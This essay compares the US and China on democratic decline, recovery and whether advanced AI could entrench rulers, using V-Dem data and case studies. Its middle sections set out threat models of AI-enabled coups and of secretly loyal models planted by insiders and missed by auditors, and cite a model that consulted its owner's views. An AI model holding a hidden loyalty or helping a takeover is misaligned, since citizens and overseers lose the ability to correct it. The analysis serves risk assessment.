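Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 completed declines (70%) have ended in recovery, compared with 42% before then. The 70% figure leaves out 40 declines that were still under way at the end of 2022. This makes quick recoveries overrepresented, because a country that keeps declining for 15 years isn't counted until its decline ends. If none of those 40 declines ended in recovery, the rate since the mid-1990s would be 37%.

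The sample also includes many countries very different from the United States. More than half of the 98 recoveries happened in countries that were already autocracies when the decline began. Others, such as Denmark's recovery after the Second World War, followed a foreign occupation.

A January 2025 policy brief from V-Dem covers only the 99 declines that began in democracies. In about 80% of them, democracy broke down, meaning the country became an autocracy by V-Dem's standards. In 46%, democracy broke down and then returned. Countries stopped the decline before a breakdown in only nine cases, eight of them since 1994.

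Kaufman (2025) is more optimistic, pointing out that many episodes of backsliding do not end in the collapse of democracy. The disagreement may partly be about definitions. For example, V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, but the opposition could still win an election there in 2026.

### How long recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used the same data to test whether democratic recoveries last. They studied countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and counted a recovery as lasting if the country's score did not fall by more than 0.05 over the next five years. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Since then only two have passed, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

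Bianchi and colleagues put the recent success rate at 10.5%, but their own counts give 12.5%. They list 21 recoveries since 1994, of which five were too recent to judge and two of the other 16 succeeded. Both rates are very low, but the test is strict, because a country can fail it by slipping a little without becoming an autocracy again.

The United States has already had a recovery that didn't last. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell during Trump's first term and had partly recovered by 2023. V-Dem's January 2025 brief listed the country alongside Brazil and Poland as a recent example of a democracy that had survived a decline. By the end of 2025, the US score was far lower than it had been in 2020.

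These two sets of findings are compatible, because one concerns how often countries recover and the other how long the recoveries last. Both matter for the control of AI. A country that swings between better and worse governments is much less dangerous than one where nobody can remove the rulers. But each swing could give another leader who wants to abuse powerful AI control of it.

### Poland, Brazil and Zambia

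Voters in all three countries removed a government that had weakened democracy. The new governments then had very different results.

| Country | Liberal Democracy Index before recovery | Index in 2025 | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 0.41 (2022) | 0.64 | Improving, but below its 2015 level |
| Brazil | 0.54 (2022) | 0.70 | Improving, but deeply polarised |
| Zambia | 0.31 (2019) | 0.38 | Slipping back; an autocracy again by V-Dem's standards |

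In Poland, the Law and Justice party won power in 2015. It took control of public broadcasting and filled the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws, with loyal judges. A broad coalition led by Donald Tusk won the 2023 election and began to undo this, but the Tribunal obstructed Tusk's media reforms. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, vetoed bills to reform the Tribunal. In June 2025 another candidate backed by the party won the presidency, so the government still faced a hostile president with veto power.

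Tusk could have moved faster by ignoring the Tribunal, but that would have weakened the rule of law he had promised to restore. Governments that repair institutions lawfully often have to work through officials the previous government appointed to stop them.

Brazil's democracy recovered more. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, supported by nine parties, defeated President Jair Bolsonaro in 2022. Bolsonaro's supporters attacked government buildings soon afterwards, but the courts later barred him from office and convicted him of attempting a coup. He began his prison sentence in November 2025. Some of his legacy is harder to undo, because he put hundreds of military personnel into senior government jobs and many Brazilians still believe his false claim that the election was rigged.

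Hakainde Hichilema won Zambia's 2021 election promising to restore democracy, after the previous government had imprisoned him on treason charges. His government stopped treating criticism of the president as a crime. But as economic problems continued and people grew frustrated, it began to obstruct opposition parties and introduced an intrusive cybercrime law. Bianchi and colleagues think this is common, because opposition leaders who win power have good reasons to keep the extra powers their predecessors accumulated.

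V-Dem's scores stop at the end of 2025, so they can't show whether Zambia's or Brazil's position changed after the general elections both countries scheduled for 2026. In the 2025 scores, Poland and Brazil both ranked above the United States.

### Hungary after 16 years

Hungary had the largest of the current declines that V-Dem tracks. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, returned to power in 2010. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from about 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2025. Orbán's government removed checks on its power, restricted the press and interfered with elections.

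V-Dem warned in its 2025 brief that reversing a decline becomes "close to impossible" after ten years. No democracy in its data had regained its old level after a decline that long, with the possible exception of Bolivia. But in April 2026, after 16 years of Fidesz rule in Hungary, Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Fidesz, and Orbán conceded. Tisza won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, helped by electoral rules Fidesz had shaped, which turned about half of the votes into two-thirds of the seats.

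Hungary shows that voters can remove a government even after a very long decline, as long as votes still count. Its recovery doesn't yet refute V-Dem's warning, because its score is still far below its earlier 0.77. Magyar has an advantage over Tusk because his two-thirds majority can change the constitution. Orbán used the same power to write a new constitution in 2011, so Hungarians now depend heavily on Magyar to limit his own use of it.

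### What an American recovery would need

In V-Dem's 2026 report, Nord and colleagues identify three things that help countries recover: strong institutions, such as courts and fair elections; a united opposition backed by protesters, civil society and the press; and a quick response. Most recoveries begin around the end of the first electoral cycle after the decline starts. V-Dem dates the American decline from 2024, so that point would come around the 2028 presidential election.

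V-Dem's 2026 report lists legislative checks among the things that slow democratic decline, but its 2025 brief says that legislatures can do very little once a decline has started. If the brief is right, the 2028 election matters much more than the Democratic victory in the midterms.

A new president would not automatically restore the old limits. The Supreme Court has given presidents more control over independent agencies, and a president of either party might want to keep it. Some of the damage would also take years to repair. Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 federal employees left the government in 2025. Supporters see the cuts as a way to make government cheaper and more accountable to the president, but a later president who disagreed could not quickly replace the departing employees' experience.

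### Few countries resemble the United States

America's wealth is a reason for optimism. In *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, Levitsky and Way (2023) attribute the survival of many newer democracies to economic development and the difficulty of consolidating authoritarian rule. Przeworski and Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. The United States is many times richer than that. But Hungary was also richer than that in 2018, when V-Dem reclassified it as an autocracy.

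The age of American democracy may help too. Chile and Uruguay had long democratic traditions, but their armed forces still took over in 1973. Uruguay returned to democracy in 1985 and Chile in 1990. Neither case fits Nord and colleagues' definition of a recovery well, because the dictatorships lasted so long. The chance that a country recovers within a few decades may therefore be higher than Nord and colleagues' 48%.

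No past case combines America's wealth, the age of its democracy and the speed of its recent decline. Poland and Hungary became democracies only around 1990. Brazil and Zambia are much poorer than the United States. Some countries that Germany occupied in the 1940s were rich and well-established democracies, but they lost their freedom to a foreign army and regained it when that army left.

Even a few cases that closely matched the United States would be weak evidence. If three rich, old democracies had declined as far as the United States and all three had recovered, the true chance of recovery could still be only 50%, because at that rate all three would recover one time in eight. The historical rates are a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but we can't use them to tell whether the American chance of recovery is 50% or 80%.

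### How one-party regimes end

One-party regimes usually last longer than other dictatorships. In 1999 the political scientist Barbara Geddes found that, among authoritarian regimes since 1946, military regimes lasted about 9 years on average, regimes built around one person about 15, and single-party regimes about 23. A ruling party can give ambitious people a career inside the system, so they have less reason to overthrow it.

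The CCP has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet Communists (74) or Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (71). Levitsky and Way have found that regimes born in violent revolutions, like China's, are especially durable. Their founders destroy rival centres of power and build armies loyal to the party.

Such parties sometimes lose power, in different ways. In Taiwan, the ruling Kuomintang ended martial law in 1987, allowed competitive elections and lost the presidency in 2000. Mexico's ruling party also lost the presidency that year, after accepting an independent electoral authority. The Soviet party began reforms it could not control, and the Soviet Union broke up. In East Germany, mass protests forced the ruling party from power after Moscow made clear it would not send troops to stop them.

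Taiwan is the most hopeful precedent for China, but the Kuomintang depended on American support and faced an organised opposition. The CCP has neither of these reasons to open up. It has also studied the Soviet collapse closely, and Xi has blamed it partly on Soviet leaders' failure to defend their ideology and keep control of the army.

Xi's concentration of power could make the regime less durable, since Geddes found that dictatorships built around one person end sooner. They are also more likely to end violently. Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz found in 2014 that more than half of the dictatorships that had ended since the Second World War were followed by another dictatorship.

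Xi's death would not reliably lead to democracy either. Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in 92% of cases.

### How China changes policy without changing its rulers

The party has nevertheless made some of the largest policy changes in modern history. Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and the persecution and disorder continued in some form until his death in September 1976. Within a month, his successors arrested four of the movement's leading supporters, including his widow. Under Deng Xiaoping, the party let families farm for profit, opened the country to foreign investment and officially condemned the Cultural Revolution as a grave mistake.

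These reforms improved hundreds of millions of lives and didn't need voters' approval. But they had to wait until Mao died, because his colleagues were unable or unwilling to remove him even though they could see the damage for years.

The party's improvements can be reversed too. Xi undid much of the collective leadership and the term limits that Deng's generation had introduced to prevent another Mao. The people who had benefited from those limits had no independent courts or elections to defend them with.

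The end of zero-Covid shows how quickly China can change a policy when its leader agrees. For almost three years, the government used mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns to try to eliminate the virus. In November 2022, ten people died in an apartment fire in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue. Protests spread to cities across the country, and some people in Shanghai called for Xi to step down. On December 7, less than two weeks after the fire, the government dropped most of its restrictions.

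The protests weren't the only cause, since a more contagious variant was already escaping the controls and lockdowns were hurting the economy and local governments' budgets. The controls ended suddenly, before enough elderly people had received booster shots, and a great many died that winter. Still, the party abandoned a policy that Xi had personally championed, which suggests that public anger can affect its decisions.

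However, Xi stayed in power, and police later detained some of the protesters. China can change a policy that hurts the party, but its citizens have no regular way to remove the leader who made it.

An abuse of AI would often be harder to reverse than zero-Covid. Lockdowns threatened growth and provoked unrest, so Xi had selfish reasons to end them. He would have little reason to give up an AI system that identified his rivals. Chinese leaders are more likely to correct an AI policy that threatens the party, such as the release of a model that officials can't control.

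Replacing a leader doesn't always change the policy. The bulk collection of Americans' phone records began under President George W. Bush, a Republican, and continued under Barack Obama, a Democrat. Elections give a new leader the chance to stop an abuse, but that leader may keep it because it is useful.

### Prospects over 5, 10 and 30 years

The two countries' calendars show how often each could replace its leader without a crisis:

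| Period from December 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 presidential election | 1 party congress; Xi would be 78 |
| 10 years | 3 presidential elections | 2 party congresses; Xi would be 83 |
| 30 years | 8 presidential elections | 6 party congresses; Xi would be 103 |

Over five years, the United States has a large advantage. The Constitution doesn't let anyone be elected president more than twice, so Trump should leave office in January 2029, and voters will choose a successor who may or may not continue his policies. In China, Xi could stay in power the whole time without breaking any rule. But even the American system changes slowly compared with AI. A typical recovery from democratic decline takes about nine years, while Anthropic hopes for an American lead in AI of 12 to 24 months.

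Ten years is long enough for a typical recovery, and past declines suggest that the United States has about an even chance of recovering, or a better one if wealth and long experience of democracy help. V-Dem thinks recovery becomes much less likely after about ten years. If American democracy were still declining in 2036, the case for treating the decline as temporary would be weak. Xi might have retired or died by then, but another party leader would probably have replaced him.

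China is more likely to become a democracy over 30 years than over 5, because even unlikely events have time to happen. Suppose one-party rule has a 2% chance of ending each year. The chance of it ending would be 10% within 5 years, 18% within 10 and 45% within 30. If half of those endings led to another dictatorship, the chance of democracy would be about half of each figure. The 2% is invented. All the historical rates come from a time when rulers still needed large numbers of people to stay in power.

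The American advantage in reversibility is therefore probably greatest over the next decade. After that, it depends on whether American democracy has recovered. If the opposition could still win elections, Americans would have eight chances in 30 years to replace a bad president. Otherwise, they would have to wait, as Chinese citizens do, for their rulers to die, fall out with each other or change their minds.

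## Whether advanced AI would make either government permanent

About half of past democratic declines ended in recovery, but all of those recoveries happened while rulers still needed people to carry out their orders. If AI can do the work of soldiers, police and officials, past recoveries may be a poor guide to the future. AI could then lead to entrenchment, where nobody can remove those in power. If that happened in the United States, the country would lose its advantage over China in replacing bad leaders.

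### Why rulers have needed other people

On December 3, 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag lawmakers out, which he denied. Many soldiers and police held back, 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office four months later, it said the resistance of citizens and the half-hearted conduct of the troops had made the vote possible.

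Refusing orders doesn't always stop a crackdown. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The army court-martialled him, other officers took over, and the crackdown went ahead. A ruler can replace one general, but not most of an army in a single night, so the protection comes from having many people who could each refuse. A thousand drones running the same model don't provide that protection, because they will probably all obey or all refuse.

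*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people's interests largely because they depend on those people. States need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they rely on most citizens to follow the law without being forced. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its security services. The paper predicts that governments will replace people with AI because rival countries will do so and because machines are cheaper. AI systems that stay under control also don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience.

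### Surveillance and policing with fewer police

By 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people and ran roughly 180,000 informants to watch a population of 16 million. It still collected far more information than its officers could use. AI could read all of it, connect a phone call to a bank transfer and a face on a camera, and pick out the few people likely to organise a protest.

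China is much closer to this than the United States, but its surveillance still takes a lot of labour. When the authorities tightened their control of Xinjiang, they advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in one year because they needed people to run checkpoints, visit homes and make arrests.

AI will probably replace the analysts who identify opponents before it replaces the officers who arrest them, since analysis needs only software while an arrest needs a person or a very capable robot. For a time, a government might be able to identify every opponent but still depend on people to detain them. It might not have to detain many, because frightening the right 50 people could prevent a protest that would otherwise take an army to stop. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which looks at authoritarian practices in democracies as well as dictatorships, notes that modern autocrats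 often prefer manipulating information to open repression, and use harassment and threats to deter opposition early.

The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and most of them answer to local or state officials, so a president would find it hard to take control of them all. But federal agencies can buy personal data from private companies, and American models would be better than Chinese ones at analyzing it.

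A model two years behind the frontier may be good enough to track dissidents, so export controls probably can't stop the CCP from using AI to entrench itself at home.

### AI that obeys one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power in an established democracy. In one route they describe, which needs no secrecy, a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems, justifying each step on grounds of cost or national security, and has developers train those systems to follow the leader's instructions. Once the people who might have refused an order no longer hold the jobs in which refusing would matter, the leader can cancel an election or ignore a court.

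An American president's lawful powers would help with the early steps toward permanent rule. The Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, has counted more than 120 powers that become available when a president declares a national emergency. Another law lets the president take control of communications networks during a war or the threat of one. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. The Supreme Court can also reject a president's use of emergency powers, as it did with Trump's tariffs, but its ruling would work only if the people or machines carrying out the president's orders obeyed it.

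Much would therefore depend on how developers trained the machines. Soldiers have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but Congress has not passed an equivalent requirement for military AI. A model that obeyed the president in everything would provide no check on a coup, but one that reliably refused to help would refuse in every unit at once, which could be a stronger check than the consciences of 100,000 soldiers. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about who decides what a model will refuse to do.

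Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments set rules for their own use of advanced AI and buy it for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's model would help with a coup, another's might not. Using several suppliers works as a safeguard only if their models differ and the government can't drop a supplier for being uncooperative.

China would have to change much less than the United States would. Xi already has the final say over the army, and after purging so many commanders, he has an obvious reason to want weapons that can't conspire against him. He wouldn't need to hide that they were built to obey him. China's AI models are weaker, but the country makes most of the world's small drones, so it might be quicker to build the machines.

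### Loyalties that nobody declared

An American who wanted personal control of the government's AI would probably have to keep that control secret. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be an executive at an AI company, a foreign state or anyone else with enough influence over the model's training.

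Researchers can already train simple versions into open-weight models, and auditors who can only question the model and read its answers fail to detect them. The paper also mentions a leading public model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, whose company xAI had built it. The company said the model had inferred that it should check what its makers thought. If so, a model can come to favour its owner without anyone planning it.

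A secret loyalty could tilt a chatbot's answers, but in an army's drones it could decide who wins a coup, and some past coups have needed only a few battalions. Davidson and colleagues add that once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to them. An engineer who joined the company later might then find nothing suspicious in anything a human had written.

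*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, identifies company insiders as the greatest concern because they have access to the model, have a cover story for being there and can expect to stay in their jobs. It also predicts that several governments will have agents inside the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated. China could in principle plant a secret loyalty to itself in an American model that Washington then used everywhere, which would make American leadership in AI only nominal.

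Secret loyalties may be easier to detect than other kinds of misalignment. A secret loyalty has to favour somebody, so testers can check how a model treats the people and governments most likely to have planted one, whereas with a misaligned AI they may not know which goal to look for. American companies also have rivals and critics with a strong interest in exposing them. But secret loyalties are a greater danger in the United States than in China, because Chinese leaders could openly order what Americans would have to conceal.

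Davidson and colleagues worry about a few officials or executives having sole use of a model far ahead of everyone else's, with superhuman skill in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They would have more expert help than any ministry, without relying on employees who might resign in protest. Such models will probably exist first in the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes a scenario in which, if developers keep AI under control, power passes by default to a few dozen technology executives and members of the executive branch, who are too divided to be "crushingly dictatorial". Elites would still compete, but there would be far fewer of them, and voters would no longer settle their disputes.

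### A government that doesn't need taxpayers

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to weaken a slower and less visible check on governments, their dependence on citizens' taxes. That dependence gives governments reason to educate citizens, keep them healthy and give them some say. If AI did most of the work, governments would get their money from taxes on AI companies' profits instead and would lose little by ignoring everyone else. They compare such governments to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. Rulers of these states can buy the loyalty of the army and the rich without taxing the public or answering to it.

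The American government would find it harder to do without its people's work, because it relies more on taxing their earnings. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes provide more than 80% of federal revenue. In China, individual income tax brought in only about 8% of tax revenue in 2024, and taxes on companies and sales brought in much more. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the Chinese government still needs people to earn and spend in order to collect sales taxes on what they buy.

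But oil doesn't always produce dictators. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make governments more authoritarian. Norway already had strong courts, parties and elections, and voters used them to decide who would control the oil money. That is encouraging for a country whose institutions are strong when AI becomes its main source of income. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians to work as police officers, soldiers and judges, and a government with very advanced AI might not need people for those jobs.

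This mechanism is also the slowest, and a coup could happen long before it took effect. Wages would have to shrink to a small part of the economy before taxpayers lost their importance, which would probably take years even if AI advanced very quickly.

### Could AI make rulers less secure?

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it crosses borders easily, develops in ways its makers don't expect, and can't be tortured or threatened into obedience. AI would also put many people out of work, giving them a reason to rebel.

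The argument about unemployment is weak if machines also do the policing, since angry citizens are much less dangerous to a ruler whose enforcers don't sympathise with them. The argument about disobedient AI is stronger, because a ruler who dismissed the army and then lost control of the AI that replaced it would have no one to turn to. But that would likely be a disaster, and it wouldn't bring back elections. The argument also offers little reassurance if AI does obey, which is the case that matters here.

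*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes stories of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment or a surveillance scandal could interrupt that progress, particularly in a country where the people losing power can still vote. Americans would have more ways than Chinese citizens to turn anger over either into policy.

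AI could also strengthen the checks on a government. A congressional committee with a good model could read every contract an agency had signed, and a small newspaper could investigate as much as a large one does now. How much this helped would depend on who had access to the best models. If the president's lawyers used the best model and the president's opponents used last year's, the president's advantage over them might be larger than it is now.

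### The forecasts and the political calendar

None of this would matter much to the comparison if advanced AI were 30 years away, because American democracy would probably have either recovered or collapsed by then. But many forecasters now expect it far sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027. It defined this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if it could hire the best researchers in the world. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

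| Date | Political event | AI Futures Project forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 3, 2027 | Democrats take control of Congress | |
| 2027 | Chinese party congress, due in the autumn | Superhuman AI researcher likely arrives |
| End of 2027 | | 35–65% chance that AI already outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks |
| November 7, 2028 | US presidential election | |
| January 20, 2029 | New US president takes office | |

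If this is right, the first AI that could replace most officials has a good chance of arriving while Trump is president and Democrats control Congress.

The main evidence for the forecast is striking but thin. METR, a research organisation that measures AI's abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues had thought such a large effect was very unlikely by November 2026. In August, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress saw only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group calls its attempt to explain the error highly preliminary, and the forecast could change again, since it has already moved this far in three months.

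Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates, though. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that professional forecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and the advances they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

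Governments won't replace officials with AI as soon as it can do their jobs. Agencies have to buy the systems, connect them to their records and learn to trust them, and armies need factories to build robots. These delays give Congress and the courts some time to respond. They offer less protection against a small group with exclusive access to AI that is superhuman at hacking or strategy, since that group wouldn't need to put AI into every office first.

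The condition of the checks when the capability arrives matters most. Their average condition over several decades can be misleading, because a full recovery in 2035 would not protect Americans in 2028. Suppose weakened American institutions would stop 30% of attempts to use AI to stay in power, and recovered ones would stop 60%. If there is an even chance that the capability arrives before they recover, they would stop 45% of attempts on average. If the chance of it arriving before then is 80%, they would stop only 36%.

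Even with an opposition Congress, the 74 days between the next presidential election and the inauguration may be the most dangerous time. If the president's party loses, the outgoing administration will still command the army, the intelligence agencies and whatever AI those agencies use. A president who tried to stay in power after such a loss would once have needed thousands of people to help, but with AI might need far fewer.

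Slowing AI down until 2029 would help mainly if Congress used the extra time to pass laws on what military and police AI must refuse to do. The delay alone might not help, because the next president could be more dangerous than this one and the next Congress could be more compliant.

Timing matters much less in China. The party congress in 2027 could produce a successor to Xi, but no court, legislature or newspaper could probably stop a Chinese leader from misusing advanced AI, whether it arrives in 2027 or 2035. Lifland and colleagues also think that if American companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training methods and perhaps the model itself. An early American breakthrough could therefore give both governments advanced AI at a bad time.

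### What a 1% risk adds up to

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that a regime that used AI to pursue its goals could last for millions of years, as long as its makers had solved the problem of aligning AI and it could defend itself against outsiders. Dictatorships have usually ended because the leader died, successors changed their minds, insiders rebelled or foreigners invaded. But AI systems don't age, and a regime could store exact copies of its goals and have the systems pursuing them check one another against the originals, so that the goals never drifted. Relying on Scott Alexander's hope that a secure ruler would be lenient is much riskier on this timescale, because nobody could correct the ruler if that hope proved wrong.

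Over such a long time, even a small risk becomes large. If a democracy has a 99% chance of surviving each period, its chance of surviving *n* periods is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 98% for two periods, 50% for 69, and just under 1% for 459. If each period is a year, the chance falls below 1% in 2485. If each is a four-year presidential term, that takes 1,836 years.

This calculation shows that even a low risk of permanent democratic collapse is too high if it never falls. Democracy isn't necessarily doomed, though, because the risk could fall. If people learned from experience and halved the risk every period, starting at 1%, democracy's chance of surviving forever would be about 98%.

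The same arithmetic applies to dictatorships. A one-party state with a 99% chance of surviving each period would be almost certain to fall within 459 periods. The long-run outcome depends on whether a country can recover after a change for the worse. If a democracy had a 1% chance of collapsing into dictatorship in any year, and a dictatorship had a 2% chance of becoming a democracy, the country would be democratic about two-thirds of the time over the very long run. If AI cut the 2% to zero and left the 1% unchanged, the country would eventually become a dictatorship and stay one.

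The calculation therefore can't determine which country would be the safer leader in 2028, but it does show why a country's starting point could matter so much. If AI made existing political systems permanent, China would remain a one-party state, while the United States would remain a damaged democracy that might still use AI to protect its elections and courts. The United States would keep this advantage only if nobody used AI to end those elections first.

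How permanent a regime would be also depends on which country it governs. Foreign rivals could still outcompete a government that was entrenched at home, shelter its exiles or defeat it in a war, unless it had a decisive strategic advantage over them. Concentrating compute in the United States is meant to put it ahead, so an American dictatorship, though less likely than a continuation of the Chinese one, could be much harder for the rest of the world to escape.

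## How each country treats people outside its borders

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China. A leading country's conduct abroad would matter more to them than its treatment of its own citizens, and the two can be very different. In 1900 Britain was among the world's freest countries, but it ruled hundreds of millions of people who had no vote in British elections.

### Which American checks protect foreigners

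American courts and elections protect Americans much better than they protect anyone else. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not stop American agents from searching a Mexican suspect's home in Mexico without a warrant. In 2008 Congress let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person.

Proposed safeguards for AI also leave out foreigners. Anthropic defied the Pentagon over mass surveillance of Americans specifically, and Amodei's limits on surveillance and propaganda concern what a government does to its own citizens. An American agency could respect all these limits and still use AI to profile the entire population of Kenya.

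Foreigners benefit indirectly from American freedoms. In 2004 American news organisations published photographs of US soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and military courts convicted several of the soldiers. In 2008 the Supreme Court let foreigners held at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention. Opposition at home helped end the Vietnam War, although the war had killed more than a million Vietnamese by the time American troops left. Chinese citizens who objected to a war could not turn to an independent newspaper or court, or vote the government out.

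### What the United States has done with its power

Since the Second World War, the United States has promised to defend dozens of countries, including Japan, South Korea and most of Europe. It opened its market to exports from Japan, South Korea and later China, which helped all three grow richer. PEPFAR, the HIV programme that President George W. Bush began in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives by the government's own estimate. In *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*, a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Thomas Carothers credits the United States with doing more than any other country to spread democracy, though he calls its efforts inconsistent and sometimes misconceived.

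The United States has often attacked or undermined foreign governments. The political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change a foreign government during the Cold War. The 2003 invasion of Iraq began a conflict that killed well over 100,000 civilians.

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. In February the United States began military action against Iran. Presidents of both parties have said that Iran must not get a nuclear weapon, but Carothers thinks the White House went ahead without studying in depth how Iran might respond, for example by closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route.

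The Trump administration has also pressured friendly countries. In January 2026 Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory, but withdrew the threat within days. In 2025 he announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods while demanding that Brazil stop prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro. Carothers adds that Trump endorsed a candidate in Honduras's presidential election and made $20 billion for Argentina conditional on a right-wing victory there. Supporters reply that pressure works. In 2025, for example, NATO's members agreed to a large increase in military spending that American presidents had sought for years.

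The International Criminal Court has investigated American personnel and Israeli leaders. The US government says the court has no authority over countries that never joined it, and by the end of 2025 the administration had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors. One of them, the French judge Nicolas Guillou, said American companies had closed his accounts, including those with Amazon and PayPal. If hospitals and governments around the world came to depend on American AI, a president might be able to cut them off in the same way.

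### What China has done with its power

China uses force mostly near its borders. It claims Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people, and in December 2025 its forces practised blockading the island's ports. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea, but China ignored the ruling. In June 2024 Chinese coast guard personnel with knives and axes confronted Philippine sailors near a disputed reef, and one sailor lost a thumb.

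Farther away, China has mainly used trade restrictions and arrests. After Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid in 2020, China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine, and it didn't lift them all until 2024. In December 2018, it detained two Canadians days after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at the request of the United States. It held them for almost three years and freed them when the executive went home.

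The Chinese Communist Party continues to pursue some people after they emigrate. Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of HK$1 million (about $130,000) for help in arresting activists who live in countries such as Britain and the United States. Freedom House attributes to China more than a fifth of the physical attacks, detentions and deportations of exiles that it recorded between 2014 and 2024, the largest share of any government.

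Steven Feldstein, a Carnegie researcher, found in 2019 that Chinese companies supplied AI surveillance technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32. Buyers don't necessarily use it for repression, and many police forces want it to fight ordinary crime.

China also offers poorer countries things they want, including roads, ports and cheap AI models. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) write that China has repeatedly proposed "inclusive" global rules on AI since 2023, while the US government has stayed wary of international forums. They warn that Chinese standards put the Communist Party's security first. For example, a benchmark from one state think tank tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims. A country that adopted such standards could import some of China's censorship.

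### Is China likely to conquer anyone?

Arjun Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, argues that Americans who want to win the AI race mix up three fears: that China would overthrow Western governments, that a richer and more admired China would inspire other countries to copy its system, and that AI would make the CCP too strong for the United States to overthrow. Panickssery thinks that most people have the first fear in mind, and that it has no basis.

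His main evidence is that China, as far as he can tell, has never attacked a country it doesn't border or covertly tried to topple a foreign government. It has one foreign military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea. The United States has more than 700 foreign bases and spends 3.4% of its GDP on its military, compared with China's 1.7%. China has also promised unconditionally never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has settled most of its land borders peacefully, often accepting the smaller share of the disputed territory.

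Panickssery attributes this record partly to ideology. He quotes former secretary of state Henry Kissinger, who wrote that American exceptionalism is "missionary" and that China "does not proselytize". On this view, Americans expect China to impose its system on the world because they would do so themselves.

The historical claim is slightly too strong, since a Chinese fleet fought in Sri Lanka around 1411 and carried off a local king. The record is also less reassuring for China's neighbours, 14 of which share a land border with it. The People's Republic fought American-led forces in Korea from 1950, India in 1962, the Soviet Union in 1969 and Vietnam in 1979. Beijing wouldn't consider an invasion of Taiwan an attack on a foreign country, but the Taiwanese would suffer just as much.

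Panickssery gives the best reply to his own argument. In 1895 a European might have dismissed American industrial growth because the United States had almost no army and rarely left its own continent. Within a few years it had taken the Philippines and Puerto Rico from Spain. China may likewise have been restrained because it lacked the navy to act otherwise. One of his readers went further, saying that a China with a monopoly on superintelligence would "obviously" take over the world if it could do so easily and with almost no downside.

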